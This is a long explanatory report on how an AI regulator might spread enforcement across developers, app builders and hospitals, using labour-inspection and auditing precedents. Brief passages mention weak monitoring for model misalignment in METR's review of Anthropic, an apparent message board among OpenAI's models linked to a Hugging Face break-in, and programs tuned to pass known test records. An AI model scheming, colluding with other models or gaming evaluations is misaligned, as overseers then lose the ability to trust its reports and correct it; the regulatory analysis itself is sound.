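The rule of thumb works for most of the table but not for fake-nude apps. These apps are harmful whoever uses them, so under the rule they should be restricted upstream. But many run on models that no developer controls anymore, and the app store is the nearest firm a regulator can reach. For harms of this kind, Curl and Rozenshtein consider making every firm in the production chain liable for the whole damage. That would help victims, but a regulator would still have to choose whom to investigate first.

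Some harms require pressing two layers at once. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users understand best how they will use a system but may not know about weaknesses that firms further up the chain have found, so nobody has all the information. In the case of the missing page, pressing the hospital works only if its contract requires the app builder to explain how the program selects pages.

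The table doesn't show who is most to blame. Curl and Rozenshtein discuss the principle that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, and show how hard it is to apply. If a chatbot invents medical advice, the developer could have trained it to be more cautious, the firm offering it could have added a warning, and the user could have checked the advice. A regulator with four officials to assign only needs to know which firm's change would prevent the most harm for the time they spend.

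### Keeping random inspections at the bottom

Even a regulator that puts most of its effort into developers should test some finished products chosen at random. Otherwise it has to rely on developers to estimate pass-through, and they benefit from a high figure.

Random tests are also the best way to notice when a rule backfires. In the example with the 0.49 floor, the builder nearly doubles its own effort while the product gets worse. An official who read only the builder's paperwork would conclude that the rule had worked, but running the program on the invented patient records would show that it now missed more allergies.

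Fifty random tests a year at two weeks each would take 100 weeks, or about 2.3 officials working 44 weeks a year. Moving those officials from deployer cases would mean nine fewer cases and about 55 fewer firms changed, though any problems fixed because of the tests would offset some of that loss. Fifty tests a year could detect only large changes in the failure rate. A fall from 50% in the first year to 30% in the second would be just statistically significant by the usual standard. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take several hundred tests a year.

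The regulator needs a more complete list to sample from than the garment surveys had. Customer lists from model developers and software vendors would be closer to complete, though they would leave out products built on open-weight models. Some of those products would appear in hospital purchasing records or app stores.

The tests may also deter violations. Curl and Rozenshtein cite crime research showing that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity, and infer that better detection may be worth more than larger fines. With fifty tests among several thousand builders, detection is far from certain. A regulator could improve the odds by running all fifty in one trade each year without announcing which. If 400 companies sold medical notes software, each would face a one-in-eight chance of being tested in the year the regulator chose that trade.

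### Capture by a few rich firms

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public, can happen without corruption. In the example, 12 officials spend a whole year on three developers. They depend on those companies for documents, access and technical explanations, meet the same few lawyers, and know that the companies pay much better than a public office. If a developer hired two of the four people working on its case, the regulator would lose half its knowledge of that company.

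Curl and Rozenshtein see a risk of regulatory capture at both ends of the chain. They cite the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that highly concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators. The concentration that makes developers worth pressing therefore also makes them powerful. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that agencies for a single sector develop close relationships with the firms they oversee, which can weaken enforcement over time. Shifting the whole staff from developers to hospitals would therefore replace one risk of capture with another.

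Financial ties between the companies add to the difficulty. Cen and colleagues describe possible circular financing, in which one company invests in a second, the second in a third, and the third in the first. An official who relies on one company's account of another should check whether either has invested in the other.

The backfiring model can help a regulator judge what developers lobby for. In the simple example, the developer would earn a profit of 0.41 under a floor of 1 on the builder alone, compared with 0.25 under floors on both firms and 0.19 with no rule. A developer that calls for strict duties on its customers and none on itself may be asking for the arrangement that earns it the most. A request for duties on both is more credible, although it could also be meant to burden smaller rivals.

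Some safeguards place little burden on the regulator. It can disclose its meetings with companies, move officials to a different company when a case ends, and have someone outside the case team review any decision to drop it. Moving officials mid-case would waste what they had learned. Barring former officials from working for the companies they investigated is a greater burden, because a long ban would put off applicants, and the AI Office already finds it hard to hire.

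The random tests are a further safeguard if the regulator publishes the results every year, whatever they show. A case team that has grown too close to a developer may believe the developer's reports of progress. That would be harder if the tests showed that the share of notes programs missing an allergy had not fallen for three years.

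## Writing the agreement and checking that it is kept

A developer or hospital group that gives in to a regulator will usually sign a monitoring agreement, as American clothing manufacturers did. Weak checks achieved little in the garment trade, so an AI regulator also has to write good terms and check that the firm keeps them.

### Seven terms and how they fail

Suppose a model developer agrees to make its medical customers test whether their note-writing programs leave out patients' allergies. The agreement needs seven terms, and labour inspectors have tried a version of each.

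| Term | Labour counterpart | How it fails | Version for notes programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | The contractors that sew for a manufacturer | Work moves to a workshop outside the agreement | Every medical customer, including those that buy access through a cloud company |
| What the firm checks | Payrolls, time cards, finished pieces | The payroll is false | The program's summaries of invented patient records |
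| Surprise checks | A visit without notice at least every 90 days | The contractor learns the date | Tests through an ordinary hospital account |
| Correction at the firm's expense | Back pay before the goods ship | The firm settles one case and changes nothing else | A fix in every copy and a warning to every hospital |
| Reports to the regulator | Los Angeles monitors could keep their findings from the government | Officials learn nothing, or get more than they can read | Results go to the developer and the regulator on the same day |
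| Consequences | An embargo on the goods | Nobody expects a second embargo | A ban on new customers, then loss of access |
| End date | The fixed term of an undertaking | The term ends but the violations don't | The agreement ends when random tests come back clean |

A test that reuses the same invented records would soon become unreliable, because an app builder could program its app to take special care with those records. Volkswagen did something similar when it installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. The developer should therefore write new records for each round, and whoever runs the test should use an account that looks like any other customer's.

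Correction also takes more work than it does with wages. Back pay gives underpaid workers the money they were owed, but fixing a program doesn't add a missing allergy to a patient's old summary. The agreement should make the firms responsible for finding those summaries and telling the hospitals about them.

The reports needn't overwhelm a small office. If 500 customers each send four test results a year in a fixed one-page format, one official spending ten minutes on each would need about eight working weeks to read them all.

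An agreement's end date affects staffing more than it seems to. Suppose the regulator signs six agreements a year and supervising each takes a quarter of an official's time. If none ends, the regulator has 30 agreements after five years, which occupy seven or eight of its 24 case officials. If each lasts three years, the number levels off at 18, which occupy four or five officials.

A test result is a better reason to stop checking than a date alone. Auditors were still finding breaches at 85 Degrees two years after the company signed its undertaking. If the regulator tests 60 of a developer's customers, chosen at random, and none fails, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one in twenty of all the developer's customers would fail.

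### Who picks the auditor and who pays

Most agreements leave the checking to an outside auditor, whom the firm being audited usually chooses and pays. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer at factories they had visited before.

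The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law made industrial plants with a high potential to pollute hire a private auditor every year. Each plant picked its own auditor, and many paid less than a proper audit would have cost. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on this system with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

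1. The experiment assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool, whatever the findings.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditor's readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

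This is strong evidence that the package works, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the lottery, the pool or the repeated readings. Repeating a reading is also simpler at a chimney than at an AI company. An engineer can measure the same gas again, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether a developer's monitoring is good enough. The method would transfer best to checks with a right answer, such as whether a summary of an invented patient record mentions the patient's allergy.

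An AI version would need a levy on developers, which at 0.01% of turnover would raise €2 million from a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The regulator would then pick the auditor at random and have someone else repeat a fifth of the tests. Finding enough independent auditors would be harder. If only five firms in the world can examine an advanced model and four of them have advised the developer, only one is left and the regulator cannot choose at random.

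The rules for auditing company accounts are a compromise. After the Enron scandal, the United States made a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor. It also required the lead audit partner to change every five years and set up a board to inspect auditors, funded mainly by fees on listed companies. The company still pays its own auditor, so the auditor is less independent than in the Gujarat system, but no public body has to assign auditors.

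### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

Six American companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) are about to choose auditors without any of this. They signed an accord with President Trump in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House published the agreed dates on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

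So each company picks its auditor, and presumably pays it. Each also writes the standards, and has until a month after hiring the auditor to do so. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the approach as self-regulatory. The board committee is the most promising part because it could hire the auditor, as it does for company accounts.

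Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord also leaves open who may audit, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on controls it helped to design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before the work begins, and an outside check on the auditors' quality. The demands are sensible, though Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from them.

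It is also unclear which American public body could draw the names. The natural candidate is CAISI, the government's AI safety centre, which is part of the Commerce Department. As of November, its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An auditor assigned by the centre would be independent of the developer but perhaps not of the government, which buys the developer's models and has quarrelled with at least one of the six companies. In the European Union, the AI Office could draw the names if it got the money for the pool.

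### What an outside reviewer could see at Anthropic

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that its models pursue aims nobody intended. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

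METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report, and they led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that had read only the published report would have been too confident in the monitoring. An agreement should therefore give the auditor everything the developer withholds from the public, with a list of the omissions and the reason for each.

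More access didn't settle the main question. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. In Gujarat, by contrast, everyone knew how to measure particulates, but auditors had a reason to misreport them. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so money is unlikely to explain its uncertainty. Assigning auditors by lottery and paying them from a common pool can make them honest, but adequate tests would still have to be invented. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so the gap may also widen.

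A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities also goes out of date when the developer trains a better model. An annual audit would miss this, so the agreement should require a new review whenever a new model exceeds the capabilities assumed in the last one.

### The tomato pickers' complaint line

A lead firm and its auditor are only two sources of information, and the lead firm pays for both. Farm workers in Florida created a third. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a group of migrant tomato pickers, spent the 1990s striking against the growers, with modest results. It then began campaigning against the companies that bought the tomatoes. Taco Bell gave in first, in 2005, after four years of marches and boycotts, and by 2015 McDonald's, Walmart and others had followed, according to Brudney's *Decent Labour Standards in Corporate Supply Chains*.

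Buyers in the Coalition's Fair Food Program make two main promises: to pay an extra penny or so per pound of tomatoes, most of which goes to the pickers, and to stop buying from any grower the programme has suspended. A separate body, the Fair Food Standards Council, has a staff of 11 to check growers with a combined workforce of about 30,000.

Pickers learn their rights from other pickers, during paid working hours, and can call the Council's auditors at any time of day. The Council audits every grower each season and normally interviews more than half of the workers. Its auditors ride the buses with them and visit them at home, where no supervisor is listening. Each audit starts from the previous year's list of problems. The Council also reads the buyers' monthly purchasing records to check that they have stopped buying from suspended growers.

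The programme received over 500 complaints in its first years. Almost half were valid, about a quarter were not, and another fifth were settled without a formal finding. In 54 cases the Council found that somebody had retaliated against a worker. It got a remedy each time, and everyone who had lost a job was reinstated. By August 2014 the Council had suspended seven growers and put nine on probation. A suspended grower could not sell to participating buyers for 90 to 180 days of the growing season.

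Participating buyers took only about 20% of Florida's tomatoes, yet growers of well over 90% of the crop joined. Most growers evidently could not afford to lose those buyers. Hospitals that wanted safer notes software might likewise need only a modest share of the market, as long as they all boycotted the same products.

The extra penny deals with the low prices that undermined monitoring in Los Angeles. Buyers paid almost $20 million in premiums between 2010 and 2015, and growers could keep 13% to cover their costs. If 20 hospitals each paid an extra cent per summary for 50,000 summaries a month, the app builder would receive an extra €120,000 a year, which might pay for a full-time tester.

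Brudney calls the programme substantially more successful than other corporate schemes. The Council reported no forced labour, violence by supervisors or sexual assault at participating farms in the 2013–14 season. But most of the figures come from the Council itself, they stop in 2015, and nobody compared the farms with similar ones outside the programme. Florida growers also can't move, because hardly anywhere else in the country can grow tomatoes outdoors in winter, whereas app builders can change models, customers or countries quite easily.

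The complaint line is harder to copy than the boycott. A picker knows when a supervisor has underpaid or struck somebody, but a rejected job applicant seldom knows that software was involved. A doctor who adds a missing allergy to a summary, however, has seen the fault, so a notes program could include a button that sends the correction to the regulator as well as the app builder. The button would need safeguards for patient privacy, and busy doctors would often ignore it.

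### Partnerships with outside groups

Labour inspectorates have also worked with such organisations directly. Fine (2018), in *New Approaches to Enforcing Labor Standards*, calls this "co-enforcement" and argues that each side has something the other can't easily replace. Workers are on site every day and know how the employer behaves when no inspector is there. They trust their organisations, which matters most where they fear dismissal or deportation. Only the state can compel a firm to open its books and pay a penalty.

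San Francisco's labour standards office, for example, pays community groups to find and advise underpaid workers. In 2014, employees of Yank Sing, a dim sum restaurant there, won a settlement of about $4 million with the help of a Chinese community organisation. Without that help, an official visiting the restaurant might have heard very little from the workers.

Fine draws on tripartism, a stronger version by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, two scholars of regulation. A public interest group gets the same information as the regulator, takes part in its negotiations with the firm, and has the same right to sue. A firm that wants to capture the regulator then has to capture the group as well. The group needs public money to do the job, and the arrangement fails if the people the group represents have no information or power of their own.

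The two running examples differ on that condition. A medical association or patient safety charity could sit in on talks with a developer about allergies missing from summaries, because its members see the summaries. Job applicants have no such body, since trade unions represent people who already have jobs and an organisation of rejected applicants would have trouble finding its members. For hiring software, the regulator would do better to collect the employers' records itself.

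Partnerships also take staff time and risk bias, since a union or charity may push cases that suit its own campaigns. The regulator can limit the bias by deciding for itself which cases to open. It should also put the arrangement in writing. The political economist Elinor Ostrom, whose work Fine uses, found that joint projects between officials and citizens were most likely to succeed when they had clear, enforceable contracts.

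### Three channels at the AI Office

App builders can complain to the AI Office about developers' documentation, copyright policy and security. According to 高, the Office has also opened two other channels. Anyone, including a company, can complain about a suspected breach, and people who work with a developer can report breaches through a confidential whistleblower tool.

The public channel will probably help least with ordinary products. It takes only complaints about matters that the Office alone oversees, which excludes most notes programs. People would also have to know that an AI system was involved, and not knowing this kept complaints rare in New York.

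The whistleblower tool looks more valuable. At OpenAI, some staff knew about the models' message board before the break-in at Hugging Face. Nothing suggests that any of them wanted to report it, but somebody in their position could give the Office information that no document request would uncover, because officials wouldn't know what to ask for. AI staff have more to lose than most whistleblowers, since they often hold valuable shares and their field has few employers. EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation since August. But in Florida, the pickers began to complain in large numbers only after they had seen the Council act on complaints, and the Office has not yet built a record of doing so.

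### Measuring whether pressure reaches the bottom

A regulator cannot learn from any of these sources what share of dependent firms have changed, because complaints come from places where people know how to complain and audits cover the firms on the auditor's list. To measure that share, the regulator has to test a random sample of these firms before it presses the lead firm and another afterwards. It also needs a comparison group to estimate what would have happened anyway.

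Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the notes programs built on developer A's model pass the allergy test before the regulator presses A, and 70% pass a year later. Among the programs built on developer B's model, which the regulator has left alone, the rate rises from 50% to 60%. Pressure on A then explains about 10 points of the 20-point gain:

(70 − 50) − (60 − 50) = 10

The other 10 points may reflect better models or more demanding hospitals. But B's customers may also have improved because they heard what happened to A, as unmonitored sewing workshops in New York seem to have done. In that case the 10-point estimate is too low. A second comparison group from another trade or country would help separate the two explanations. The regulator should also choose at random which developer to press first. Otherwise it will tend to pick the one with the worst customers, who have the most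 room to improve.

Firms that leave can distort the result. If developer A has 400 medical customers, 200 of them pass at the start, and 40 failing ones switch to open-weight models, the pass rate rises from 50% to 56% although no firm has improved. The regulator can avoid this by drawing both samples from the customer list as it stood on the first day and following the firms that left. If most of them moved to the same open-weight model, the regulator also knows which model to examine next.

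Adding a comparison group means many more tests. To have a good chance of detecting a 20-point effect, the regulator would need about 200 tests in each of the four groups, or 800 in all. At two weeks each, the tests would occupy all 36 officials for a year. If a standard set of invented records let one official test a program in half a day, two officials could do all 800 in the same time. A quick test is therefore worth paying for before the regulator tries to measure anything.

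Random tests are good for measuring but less good for catching the worst offenders. In a later study in Gujarat, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues had the regulator make extra inspections at randomly chosen plants. The plants complied only slightly better, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than visits to plants the inspectors chose themselves. A small office should keep its random tests for measurement and let its case teams choose their own targets.

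### Weil's four criteria and the early signs of failure

Weil's 2010 report to the Wage and Hour Division judges enforcement by four criteria. The random tests can provide evidence on each.

| Criterion | Question | Evidence from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Does the office work where violations are most common and most harmful? | Failure rates in the chosen trade and in a few others |
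| Deterrence | Do firms improve that no official has visited? | Change among firms with no link to the lead firm |
| Durability | Does the improvement last? | A second test a year after the agreement ends |
| Effect on the whole system | Have the conditions that caused the violations changed? | Prices, contracts and the fortunes of careless firms |

The garment programme in Los Angeles did well on priorities but failed on durability. It also failed on the last criterion because it left prices alone. An office that counted only signed agreements would have missed both failures.

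Waiting for several years of test results would take too long, and some signs of failure appear earlier:

- Paperwork improves while sampled conduct doesn't. If nearly every app builder now files a test report but the random tests find as many missing allergies as before, the builders have learned to write reports.
- Auditors' results bunch just inside the limit, as they did in Gujarat. If the agreement allows two omissions in 100 records, a long row of twos deserves a second look.
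- Programs do well on old test records and badly on new ones.
- Complaints stop in a trade where random tests still find faults. The people who used to complain may have given up or been warned off.
- The lead firm has never suspended anybody. A developer with 500 customers and no suspensions in two years either has remarkably careful customers or isn't checking them.
- Customers vanish from the developer's list faster than before the agreement.

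Any of these can have an innocent explanation. The response that uses the fewest resources is to test twenty of that lead firm's customers within the month and, if the tests confirm the suspicion, to apply the first consequence in the agreement immediately.
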